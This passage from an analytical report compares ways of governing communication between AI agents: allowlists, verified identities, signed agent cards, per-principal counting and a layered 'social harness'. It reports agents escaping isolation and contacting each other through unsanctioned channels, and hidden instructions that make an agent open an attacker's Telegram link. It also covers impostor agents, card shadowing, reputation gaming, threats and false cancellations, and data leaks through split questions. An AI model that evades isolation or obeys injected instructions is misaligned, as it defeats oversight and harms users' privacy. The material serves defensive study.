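Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, and this could become a bottleneck. If 200 employees each ask for two new contacts a week, the security staff face 400 decisions a week. Reid and colleagues warn that people who receive repeated approval requests start to approve them by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and letting software decide low-risk cases. An organisation that gave its agents broad permissions to save time would lose much of the benefit of the list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a fictional company that gives a procurement agent such permissions. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the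 agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

### What governments and standards bodies have published

The Australian guidance, published in May 2026, is among the most specific official advice on the subject. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. Their advice concerns an organisation's own systems more than contact between organisations.

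In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on which standards organisations use and on how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions plans for a demonstration. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and reviews further ones on a rolling basis. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".

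Zhou's proposal, like Pilot's specification, is only an Internet-Draft, and it expired in April 2026. It addresses the easier problem of communication inside one network, covering agents registered with the same operator and leaving communication between operators' networks out of scope. Reid and colleagues see a similar gap among commercial suppliers. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt incompatible identity systems, agents built on them may be unable to share one registry, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for connecting the systems.

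OpenClaw leaves its allowlist to whoever installs the agent, but some agent products give organisations more control. Microsoft has built a personal agent called Scout on OpenClaw's open-source technology and, according to Reid and colleagues, markets it with security and administrative controls for organisations. This suggests that companies want central control, but it provides no evidence of how well such control works.

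### Two failures of enforcement

To examine what happens when a system skips the credential check, Bappy and colleagues studied 147 recordings of agents working on two standard sets of test tasks. Human reviewers had already marked the errors in the recordings. In 77 of them (52.4%), Bappy and colleagues found the system identifying an agent by its place in the pipeline instead of by a credential. For example, agents often retried failed requests without checking that the same party was answering.

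The figure counts opportunities for an attacker, in systems that no one was attacking. It does not show how common the weakness is in companies' own systems. The rate was 83.9% in the programming tasks and 44.0% in the other set. The programming tasks used only one agent, so those cases must concern the agent's tools and not messages from other agents. The lower figure is probably the better guide to contact between agents.

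The researchers then built a pipeline of ten agents and replaced some of them with impostors. Other agents accepted and passed on the impostors' answers in 76% to 78% of attempts, depending on the language model. The paper's ranking of its four types of attack does not match its own figures, which is a reason for some caution about these percentages. The similar results across three companies' models still support the researchers' conclusion that the pipeline's design is at fault. The pipeline does not require credentials, so even a more capable model would have none to check.

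A second incident suggests that rules against contact can also fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Supporters of allowlists can reply that both are failures of enforcement, not of the principle. In the pipelines, nobody checked credentials, and a key check would have stopped any impostor that had not stolen a key. In the OpenAI case, the agents were not supposed to be in contact at all, so a different rule about who may talk to whom would not have helped, and open contact would have given them more freedom to communicate.

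The reply is correct, but the case for these allowlists then depends on enforcement that organisations may struggle to provide. OpenAI is a leading AI company and was running the agents itself, which should have made them easier to control than agents run by different companies. A smaller firm that shares a marketplace with strangers has less control and probably less expertise.

An allowlist covers only the channels that the organisation thought of. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. These agents were free to talk to one another, but a file in a shared folder could influence agents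 in the same way even if an allowlist stopped them from messaging each other.

Agents may also open new channels. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which Reid and colleagues also describe, hidden instructions led an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot over the messaging service Telegram. A server that checked only the approved channel would have missed these messages. To prevent this, the organisation also has to control which tools and services the agent can reach.

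An organisation that can see the whole graph can compare the links it has approved with the traffic it observes, and investigate any link that appears only in the traffic. No one can do this in a darknet, because no one has a complete list of approved links. The comparison covers only the channels that the organisation monitors, so it might still miss agents communicating through a shared folder or a private chat. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a similar check on the agents themselves, in which the organisation regularly compares its registry with the agents that are running.

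### When the organisation's interests differ

Better enforcement would not solve every problem, because the view assumes that the organisation responsible for an agent wants to prevent the harm. Sometimes it has the opposite incentive. If several sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit at their customers' expense, so a seller has little reason to remove a link that helps its agent do this.

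Agents may not need a link to raise prices together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. An allowlist could not have prevented this, because the programs, which were not language models, had no direct channel between them and could respond to one another's prices. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should look for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved, which means monitoring what agents do as well as whom they contact.

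Many personal agents have no organisation behind them, and the owner is both the principal and the person who sets the allowlist. For these agents, the second view adds little to the settings OpenClaw already offers. A company that deals with these agents can control only its own end of the link.

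## The case for open contact with verified identities

A company that sells to the public cannot list its customers' agents in advance, and an agent looking for the cheapest laptop cannot know which shop will have it. Supporters of open contact think agents are most useful in dealings like these, between parties that have never met. They would let any agent contact any other, and would address fake identities by requiring each agent's identity to be traceable to someone responsible for it.

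Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that without accountability, either people must confirm every step, which reduces agents to ordinary tools, or agents act freely and nobody can trace a fraud to its source. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes an agent that learns halfway through a task that it needs another agent's help. Someone who wrote an allowlist before the task began may not have foreseen this need.

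### How strangers' agents meet

A2A is the best-known system for open contact. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a blog post by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, dates A2A version 1.0.0 to March 2026 and a minor update to May. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains how discovery works in version 1.0.

Suppose a software travel agent needs a driving route from a mapping company that its operator has never dealt with. It can get the company's Agent Card from the company's website, a registry or settings supplied by its own operator. The card gives sample requests and lists the addresses where the mapping agent accepts messages, in order of preference. The travel agent picks the first address whose message format it supports, and gets any credentials it needs through a channel outside the A2A protocol. The company can keep the public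 card short and show a fuller one to authenticated callers.

A2A has no standard registry, so each operator must choose or build a catalogue of agents. Some check very little. A2A Registry, a community directory, lists any agent that publishes a valid card, and registration takes a single automated request. Its stated principle is "We trust the agent card." Anyone with a hundred web addresses could presumably list a hundred agents there in a few minutes.

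### What a signed card proves

A provider can sign its card with a private key. Its software first puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The client's software puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the card's contents, the check fails. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building agents, points out that the signature still works after a client has stored the card or received it through a registry. An encrypted connection protects the card only while it travels between machines.

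In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where messages are sent. A client that already has the real provider's key would detect the change. When a client meets an unfamiliar agent, it can fetch a key from an address named in the signature itself, but an attacker can create a key pair, publish the public key there and sign a false card with a valid signature.

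Ghumare seems right that signing protects a card's integrity but does not settle identity. A2A's backers sometimes claim more, as when the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". The client's operator still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A valid signature does not show that the agent has the skills on its card, or that the card's text is free of hidden instructions aimed at the client's language model. Fifty correctly signed cards may also all come from one party.

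### Four ways to make identities costly or traceable

The simplest remedy is a registration fee. At $5 per agent, 1,000 fake identities would cost $5,000, which might deter a spammer but not someone who expects to steal $50,000. An honest courier firm with 1,000 agents would pay the same. A deposit is fairer to the firm, which loses the money only if its agents break the rules. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists deposits, or "staking", among the ways to influence how agents behave in open markets. But somebody has to judge whether an agent broke the rules, and a deposit does not by itself reveal who paid it.

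Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the same system. A system can obtain it by scanning each newcomer's iris and comparing the scan with all earlier ones. An attacker would then need 1,000 willing people to get 1,000 identities. The system need not record anyone's name, so it can limit the number of accounts without making anyone answerable for what an account does. Proof of personhood also does not cover companies.

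A verifiable credential is a statement about a person or organisation that an issuer, such as a bank, has digitally signed. The recipient checks the signature and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. Lin and colleagues explain that the holder can prove one fact, such as being over 18, and keep the rest private. A credential is only as reliable as its issuer. One party may also collect credentials from several issuers and give each to a different agent.

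Principal binding links every agent's identity to a verified principal. An attacker can still register 1,000 agents, but all of them are linked to the same principal. The courier firm can register its 1,000 agents too, and loses nothing when others see that they belong together. Binding therefore suits agents better than the other methods do alone. It still depends on those methods, because someone has to issue credentials to the principals and stop one person from registering as several.

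### Binding Agent ID in detail

Lin and colleagues, who work mostly at Shenzhen University, built a prototype of such a system in 2025. They use the example of a buyer whose agent orders a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer's side would go through five steps:

1. **Verify the buyer.** An approved institution checks the buyer's identity and issues a credential. The buyer then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, to register on a blockchain without giving a name. The blockchain now holds a record with the buyer's public key and a list, still empty, of the buyer's agents.
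2. **Create the agent's identifier.** The buyer's computer combines a digital fingerprint of the agent's program, another of its settings, the buyer's user ID and a readable name. The settings include a mathematical description of the buyer's face.
3. **Register the agent.** The buyer signs a request, and the blockchain adds the agent to the buyer's public list. A separate record states who owns the agent, what it can do and whether it is running.
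4. **Authorise the task.** The agent drafts a credential that names the task, the permissions and an expiry date. The buyer passes a face scan and signs it.
5. **Convince the merchant.** The agent sends the credential with a proof that the face matched, that the settings are the registered ones and that the registered program carried out every step in order. The proof also covers the replies the agent received from the language model's server.

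A stolen key is therefore not enough to impersonate the agent, because a different program would have a different fingerprint and could not produce the proof. In Swirlwave or Pilot, a thief with the right key would pass the key check. The proof does not stop the registered program from following malicious instructions in a message, since the program would still be running as registered.

In the researchers' tests of the prototype, registering a user took about 390,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and registering an agent took about 508,000. If a unit cost a billionth of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, registering an agent would cost about $1.50. That is too little to deter many attackers, so the system has to rely on the identity check to deter them.

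Proving was slow, taking 2 minutes 43 seconds in total on a laptop-class computer: 15 seconds for the face check, 31 seconds for the settings check and about 40 seconds for each of three conversational turns. The merchant's side could check the final proof in 93 milliseconds. At that pace, a negotiation with 20 turns would need about 13 minutes of proving, which might be acceptable for a large purchase but not for hundreds of price enquiries. According to the appendix, proofs should stay a constant size, between 150 and 250 kilobytes, but in the tests they grew from 238 to 1,236 kilobytes.

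The researchers did not test their argument that the system resists Sybil identities. They reason that every agent must belong to a verified user, so each identity has a real-world cost and someone is accountable for it. But proof that a user passed an identity check does not show that the user registered only once. The system would also need a marker that stays the same each time a person registers, and the registration steps in the paper do not include one. Without it, one person might open ten user records and appear as ten principals.

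The face check has a similar gap. Its proof shows only that the numbers from the camera are close enough to those stored in the agent's settings. Someone who controlled the computer could apparently copy the stored numbers and submit them as the new scan.

### Counting principals instead of agents

Many online services try to limit each person to one account, but this rule does not work for agents because a principal may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. A retailer with 300 shops might give each shop its own purchasing agent, and a marketplace that allowed one agent per company would shut out 299 of them. But if the marketplace treated each agent as a separate customer, a dishonest company could get more votes and free trials by starting more agents. Moltbook has nearly ninety agents per principal, so a vote among its agents would mostly reflect which principals ran the most agents.

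The marketplace can avoid both problems by admitting any number of agents but counting votes and applying limits per principal. If the $500 limit in the earlier purchasing policy applied to each principal, an attacker whose 100 supplier identities traced to one principal could take only $500 in total. The marketplace should still log each agent separately, so it can switch off one faulty agent without suspending the other 299.

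Reputation scores need the same treatment. Suppose a marketplace averages ratings from one to five stars. Identities A, B and C, which belong to the same principal, each give five stars to a seller's agent, D. An unrelated customer, E, gives D one star.

| How the marketplace counts | Ratings used | D's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every identity separately | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 |
| One rating per principal | 5, 1 | 3.0 |
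| One rating per principal, if D has the same principal as A, B and C | 1 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the marketplace discards all the praise because the seller is rating itself. With 99 fakes, the ungrouped score would rise to 4.96, but the grouped scores would stay the same. Grouping does not detect collusion between separate parties, however. If A, B and C belonged to three verified principals who had agreed to praise D, the score would return to 4.0.

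Some outside information of this kind is necessary. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can be immune to Sybil attacks. A symmetric system scores participants only by the pattern of ratings among them. Knowing which principal runs each identity provides information that an attacker cannot create by adding ratings.

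### A reputation attack that needs only one identity

Xia and Wang's June 2026 study shows that an attacker may not need fake identities. It examines platforms that send each task to the agent with the best reputation for the skill involved. Because an agent may have attempted few tasks of a given kind, these platforms also count its record in related skills, at a lower weight.

The researchers used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, and did not run any agents themselves. The results covered 2,352 attempts by 14 agents at 168 tasks across seven apps. Separate scores for each skill were modestly useful. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the single best agent overall.

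They then added an attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no experience with the phone app. Agents that did well in one of these apps tended to do well in the other, so the platform had good reason to treat them as related. Each note-taking task counted a tenth as much as a phone task. The platform's estimate of an agent's phone ability was therefore:

(phone tasks × phone score + 0.1 × note tasks × note score) ÷ (phone tasks + 0.1 × note tasks)

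An honest agent with 24 tasks in each app, a phone score of 0.9 and a note score of 0.8 gets an estimate of about 0.89. An attacker with one perfect note task and no phone tasks gets 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or a perfect 1.0. The low weight on note tasks cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Doing more note tasks would not change the attacker's score, so the platform cannot prevent the attack by limiting how many an agent may do.

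In the simulation, the platform gave phone tasks to an agent that could not do them. "Regret", the gap in true ability between the best agent and the one the platform chose, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the worst. An attacker who returned under a fresh identity did just as well, and so did one who split 24 note tasks among up to six identities. The attack failed when the attacker's record included some real, unsuccessful phone attempts, because these lowered its estimated ability.

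Only one of the four defences tested worked. The platform ignored related skills until an agent had attempted at least one task of the relevant kind, which cut regret back to 0. Capping the weight of related skills had no effect, nor did estimating from the data how closely skills were related. A detector identified the attackers perfectly, but this helped only if the platform acted on its warning.

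An attacker who deliberately fails one phone task can still overcome the successful defence by completing enough note tasks perfectly. It took 64 note tasks to win phone tasks again, at which point the formula gives 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 0.86. After two failures, even 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang therefore claim only that their defence makes this attack take more work, not that it resists Sybil attacks.

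Principal binding would help against an attacker who returns under a new name, because the platform could apply the principal's bad record to the new agent. It would not stop the basic attack, in which a properly identified agent earns a genuine record in the wrong skill. The study also covers only tasks that a program can check. For translation or writing, a platform has to rely on customers' opinions, so the fake praise in the example of A, B, C and D becomes a threat again.

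### Privacy, missing issuers and borrowed names

Critics can object that verified identity compromises people's privacy. In Binding Agent ID, anyone can look up all the agents on a user's list. The list doesn't show the user's name, but if one agent reveals its owner's identity, for instance by ordering a parcel to a home address, an observer can connect the owner to all the other agents on the list.

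Supporters can reply that an agent need not show everyone the same information. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an Internet-Draft since replaced by a later one, proposed a way for A2A agents to disclose only selected facts about themselves. A marketplace could go further and accept a marker that stays the same for one principal within that marketplace but differs elsewhere. It could then count per principal without learning what the principal does on other sites. This answers the objection for most commercial uses, but a dissident who cannot risk any identity check is still better served by a darknet of friends.

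Self-hosted agents raise a different difficulty, because someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer has no employer or platform to vouch for the agent. In Binding Agent ID, the issuer instead vouches for the person, who then creates the agent's identifier at home. This excludes people without documents that an issuer accepts, and it gives issuers power over who may take part. Supporters cannot solve this by removing issuers, because Douceur's 2002 paper showed that fake identities are practically always possible without a central authority. A marketplace could admit unverified agents but limit its total dealings with them to, say, $500 a day. Fakes could use up that allowance and crowd out honest newcomers, but they could not raise the marketplace's losses above the limit.

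Criminals may also rent or steal credentials. The face check in Binding Agent ID is meant to stop thieves, but it does not prevent renting, because a person who rents out an identity will agree to the scan. Suppose 100 people each accept $20 to lend their names. The attacker pays $2,000 and, with a limit of $500 per principal, could still steal $50,000. The marketplace would have to set the limit for new principals below the likely rent, or catch the fraud after the first few cases and pursue the people who lent their names. Holding the lenders liable is probably the stronger deterrent, if a court can reach them.

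One owner could use the same trick without accomplices by forming 40 shell companies and getting each verified, so that they appear as 40 principals. The marketplace could group companies by their ultimate owner, but only where ownership records are reliable. Otherwise it could require a deposit from each company, so the owner would have to tie up money 40 times. This makes fakes more expensive than on an open registry, where they cost almost nothing. That may be enough when the owner can gain only a small amount from each identity, but not for a vote whose outcome is worth millions.

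Even a perfect identity system would not prevent all harm, because an agent with a valid credential can still send a harmful message. AGNTCY describes how OpenAI's agents, working on a legitimate cybersecurity test, escaped their isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents had a well-known principal. Verified identity can help a victim find out whom to hold responsible.

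## The case for governing messages instead of contacts

Supporters of the fourth view think that rules about contact, whether based on lists or credentials, leave most of the problem unsolved. An approved supplier can still lie about its stock, drag out a deal or fall under an attacker's control. On this view, the most important rules govern what agents may say to each other and what they may do in response. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which Chugh and colleagues had agents schedule meetings.

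### Honest agents and a shared calendar problem

The researchers gave OpenClaw agents their principals' calendars, a goal and tools for sending messages, but no guidelines on how to communicate. In one scenario, up to seven students each wanted a half-hour meeting with the same professor. In the other, the professor needed to find a half-hour when up to seven teaching assistants could all attend. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except that in some settings one of them, usually the professor's, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran each setting ten times and counted a run as a success only if everyone agreed on the times and kept their existing commitments.

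One agent that could see all the calendars could have solved either problem. Separate agents often failed, even though they were all honest. In the first scenario, the professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order students asked, then turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. When all the agents used GPT-5.4 and kept each conversation separate, success fell from 100% with three students to 60% with five. The agents sent an average of 162 messages about a single meeting between one student and the professor, because they kept exchanging thanks and acknowledgements after booking it.

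The staff meeting was harder. When the professor's agent held separate conversations, it replied to each assistant without knowing what the others had said. With seven assistants and Claude as the professor's agent, giving that agent a single memory for all its conversations raised success from 0% to 90%. A group chat needed far fewer messages, but new messages made replies out of date while agents were still writing them.

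No contact rule would have prevented these failures, because every agent was meant to communicate with the others and each one's identity was clear.

### What one faulty agent achieved

Chugh and colleagues then replaced one assistant's agent with a staller, which answered promptly but always gave an excuse for not meeting. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents scheduled the staff meeting.

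| How the agents communicated | GPT-5.4 only, 3 assistants | GPT-5.4 only, 5 assistants | With Claude, 3 assistants | With Claude, 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, single memory, all honest | 70% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Private messages, single memory, one staller | 20% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Group chat, all honest | 90% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Group chat, one staller | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

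Ten runs are too few to read much into a gap of 10 or 20 points, but in the group chat the staller cut success by at least 30 points in every case. Stalling worked because nobody had told the agents how many people a meeting needed or who could postpone it. GPT-5.4 often booked a time and cancelled it when the staller objected. Claude often booked nothing while it waited for the professor to decide. An assistant who really was busy might have sent the same messages, so the remedy is a rule about how many people must attend, not a better way to spot liars.

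Two other attacks were meant to change the outcome. In the first, a student's agent pressured the professor's agent to drop an earlier commitment and accept a particular time. In some runs it threatened to report the professor for discrimination. This attack worked in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 alone and 10% with Claude involved. In the second, an agent falsely told another that its principal's existing appointment had been cancelled. This worked in every run with GPT-5.4 alone, whichever side told the lie, and in 20% to 30% of runs with Claude. The researchers had refined their attack prompts on the GPT-5.4 agents, so the gap may be weak evidence of which model is safer.

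The models refused direct orders to lie, but a dishonest principal could get around this by telling the agent something false, which the agent then passed on in good faith. Checking whether the sending agent believes what it writes would therefore not help much. Some receiving agents noticed that nobody had confirmed the cancellation but deleted the appointment anyway.

### Five harmless questions

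The calendar experiment is the clearest case of harm done entirely through permitted contacts. An adversary had five students' agents each ask the professor's agent about a different weekday. A request for the full calendar might have looked suspicious, but each student had an ordinary reason to ask about one day, and the professor's agent answered each request separately.

The professor's agent disclosed free times and named the events on the calendar in every run, with both sets of models. The adversary got a correct schedule for the week in only 30% of runs with one set and 60% with the other, because the students' agents made mistakes in reporting, relaying or recording what they had learned. The 100% disclosure rate is therefore the better measure of how well the professor's agent protected the professor.

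An allowlist would have let all five requests through, because a professor's agent has to accept messages from students. Verified identities or a limit per principal would not have helped either, since the five agents belonged to five real people. The professor's agent received all five requests and could in theory have noticed the pattern, but five students might also ask about five different days in a normal week.

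Limiting what an agent may say would protect more than limiting whom it may talk to. A student arranging a meeting needs to know that the professor is busy at 10:00 on Monday, but not that the appointment is with a doctor. An agent that never names events would have revealed much less, however many students were working together.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a similar leak through a single go-between. On an internal platform with more than 100 agents, a tester told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second and should report back on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, all of which went to the tester. The tester never contacted the second agent directly,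 so blocking contact between them would not have prevented the leak.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

Agents may be less careful with one another than with people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) found that all 18 models tested would install malware when another agent passed on the command, although it counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded.

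Newer tests have mixed results, though none repeats that experiment. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, sent once from a human and once from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal were roughly twice as high for the agent, and the gap was larger in more capable models. These results may not carry over to agents at work, because the requests were single messages to models that had no tools and had their reasoning switched off. Martorell and colleagues also point out that the results give a dishonest agent a reason to pretend to be human.

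The pattern seems to reverse for privacy. *The Interlocutor Effect*, by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), found that models leak more personal data when they believe the recipient is an AI agent. A model could easily refuse to help an agent take someone's job but still tell it where that person lives. Current models do not reliably keep personal data from other agents, even though they do not simply obey them.

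Agents can also give too much weight to agreement. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, one attacker ran three agents with official-sounding names, which separately contacted each victim about an invented audit. Each named the other two as able to confirm it. Many victims asked them, got confirmation and handed over details of private conversations. Others refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential". This is a Sybil attack, but a victim could have defeated it by asking its own principal whether there was an audit, without having to identify the fakes.

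### The five layers of a social harness

An agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Chugh and colleagues argue that existing harnesses manage an agent's dealings with its own principal, and that agents also need a "social harness" for dealing with everyone else's agents. They divide the social harness into five layers, each relying on those below it.

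| Layer | What it does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable identities | Signs each message and ties the sender to a known principal | Prevents impersonation |
| 2. Reliable, ordered communication | Delivers group messages in one order and controls whose turn it is | Prevents agents from talking over one another or telling different members different things |
| 3. Personal firewall | Checks messages against the principal's policies and the sender's authority | Detects manipulation, threats and improper requests |
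| 4. Shared norms | Sets out who may speak next, about what, and when a task is finished | Detects breaches of the agreed procedure, such as stalling |
| 5. Social institutions | Inspect signed records and impose penalties | Investigate deception and collusion afterwards |

The second layer needs to control when agents write their messages, as well as the order in which those messages are delivered. The experiments already delivered messages in one order, but the agents still wrote their replies at the same time. Chugh and colleagues suggest that the harness should call a model only after the group has settled who speaks next. This would also prevent an agent from acting, for example by booking a room, on a message that the system later discards.

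The firewall in the third layer first checks whether a message has the right form, which ordinary software can do. A separate language model, isolated from the agent's tools and memory, then reads the content. This model cannot tell whether a claim is true, but it can check whether the sender has the authority to make it. For example, an instructor's agent may announce a new deadline, but a student's agent may not. Similarly, a rule that only the organiser can cancel an appointment would block the false cancellation, even if the firewall could not detect that it was false.

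In the fourth layer, agents working on something valuable would agree on a contract, a formal procedure for the task. A contract for the staff meeting could require four of the five assistants, allow only the professor to postpone, and end the conversation once everyone has confirmed. That would deal with the staller and the endless thank-you messages. A contract works only if someone anticipates the problem. Chugh and colleagues leave open whether people or agents should write these contracts.

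The fifth layer is needed because the others will miss things. Each agent keeps a signed record of its conversations that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the professor later suspects that someone has the whole calendar, an investigator could compare the five students' records and find the common source. The adversary would have the calendar by then, so the records can be used to punish and deter but not to undo the harm.

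The firewall also has to control what an agent sends. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained on behalf of a principal with a private limit. All but one disclosed the limit to the other side more often than they broke it, and disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations across the models. The best model represented its principal faithfully in 75% of cases, compared with 92% for a careful program with fixed rules. Telling an agent to be discreet is not enough, since Reid and colleagues cite leakage of roughly 40% when agents with explicit privacy instructions summarised meetings between several parties.

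Chugh and colleagues have tested the problems, but they have not tested the harness. Every firewall check would delay a message, and taking turns would slow down large groups. The team says researchers still have to measure these delays before the design can support large societies of agents.

### The reply from supporters of contact limits

People who prefer contact limits can accept all these experiments and still doubt that message checks will be good enough. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compared a personal assistant with and without guardrails. On tasks that encouraged it to reveal private details, guardrails raised the share of runs without a violation from 79% to 91%, which still left a violation in about one run in eleven. The share of comparable legitimate requests that went through fell only slightly, from 93% to 91%.

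With an imperfect check, the number of messages matters. An agent that receives 200 harmful messages a day and misses one in ten lets 20 through. If 190 of them come from strangers and an allowlist blocks those before the check, only one gets through. The allowlist also means a model doesn't have to read the other 190.

Yang and colleagues describe a further weakness of checks, which is that a defence can act only on what it can see. Harmless fragments may become harmful when someone combines them, and two compromised agents can hide signals to each other in messages that follow every rule. A firewall that reads one conversation at a time would miss both. Removing a link, by contrast, works even when nobody understands the messages.

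The reply is strongest against attacks from strangers and weaker against attacks from colleagues, as a live test reported by Shapira et al. (2026) illustrates. They put six agents with email accounts and full command-line access on a chat server and told the agents to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks, twenty of the researchers' colleagues found ten vulnerabilities and saw six cases of safe behaviour. A narrower contact list would have let fewer people test the agents, but many organisations would have put these colleagues on the list.

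### Where contact rules and message rules meet

The two approaches depend on each other more than the debate suggests. The firewall in the social harness takes account of whom an agent trusts, so it already contains a kind of contact list. The penalties in the fifth layer also depend on contact rules, because an institution punishes an agent by revoking its access, and other agents' firewalls then enforce the ban. Microsoft Research proposes a similar mixture. It proposes that models treat other agents' messages as untrusted and that platforms record who told what to whom, but it also proposes limits on how often agents can send messages and how far a message can travel.

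The allowlist check takes little computation, so a firewall could run after it and do the slower work of reading content only for messages from permitted contacts. Limits on what a message may be used for, like those in the wholesaler example, would also suit the calendar. A student's agent might be able to propose a meeting but not cancel one, while a stranger's agent could send only a short form.

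The two kinds of rule depend on each other, as the calendar example shows. A week of five eight-hour days has 80 half-hour slots. If the professor's agent answers only yes or no to proposed times, and lets each contact propose three a week, five students working together can learn about at most 15 slots. Twenty-seven contacts working together could check all 80. The limit on questions therefore protects the professor only if an adversary cannot easily get 27 identities onto the contact list.

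## What a trust graph can prove about fake identities

An attacker can invent 27,000 identities almost as easily as 27, so the harm depends on how many of them honest nodes accept. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since 2002, mainly for file-sharing and voting systems that people use. They found that a trust graph can limit the number of fakes an honest node accepts in proportion to the number of attack links, which are trust links between honest nodes and an attacker. The graph cannot prove that any particular identity is genuine. None of these researchers studied AI agents, so the conclusions about agents are inferences from their work.

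### Douceur's results

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked whether a computer can tell that two names on a network belong to different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them. The model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, that nobody can block or forge anyone else's messages, and that cryptography works as intended. An attacker would have more options on a real network, which makes the negative results stronger.

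Without an authority, the computer can test newcomers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted. A useful test requires something one party could not do twice at once, such as storing a large amount of random data, replying within a short time or solving a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester picks a random number. The newcomer must find other numbers to combine with it so that a standard scrambling function gives a result ending in a set number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can check the answer in a single step.

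The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can pass it 50 times and present 50 identities. For agents the ratio could be much larger, since one principal may run an agent on a home computer while another rents a data centre.

Even the figure of 50 assumes that the tester examines everyone at once. If newcomers take the test one after another, an attacker can keep solving puzzles indefinitely, each under a new name. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the data, and an attacker who has deleted some of it to make room will eventually fail. But this only works if the data fills most of each participant's disk, leaving little room for anything else.

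Letting identities vouch for one another does not help much. If a rule admits any newcomer whom five accepted identities support, five colluding attackers can each pass the test once to get one identity accepted, then vouch for as many fakes as they like. Three attackers can do the same if their combined resources equal those of eight minimal participants, because that is always enough to get five identities accepted between them.

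Vouching also fails when honest participants test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants, and a newcomer is accepted once ten participants vouch for it. An attacker with one weak computer can show one name to the first ten, a second name to the next ten, and so on, until it has 100 accepted identities.

Douceur concluded that a large network without an authority could prevent attacks using fake identities only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all participants tested all identities at the same time, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were faulty participants. Douceur thought nobody could reasonably assume these conditions or bring them about in practice.

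Some systems rely on an authority that their designers paid little attention to. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified each computer partly by its internet address, and so depended on the organisations that hand out addresses. A proposed change to the addressing rules would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities. An agent registry that allowed one listing per web domain would likewise depend on domain sellers, and each fake would cost an attacker about the price of a domain.

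These results concern parties that start out as strangers. Douceur left direct links between participants out of the model because a physical link already shows that a distinct party is at the other end. Defences based on social graphs start from trust links between people who know each other, which provide similar information.

### Many fakes, few links

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed the first of these defences. Suppose Mallory, an attacker, persuades Alice to approve a link. The two agree on a secret key outside the network, for instance by phone. Mallory can create 1,000 identities and link them to one another in any pattern, but Alice's computer treats every message sent under that key as coming through one link.

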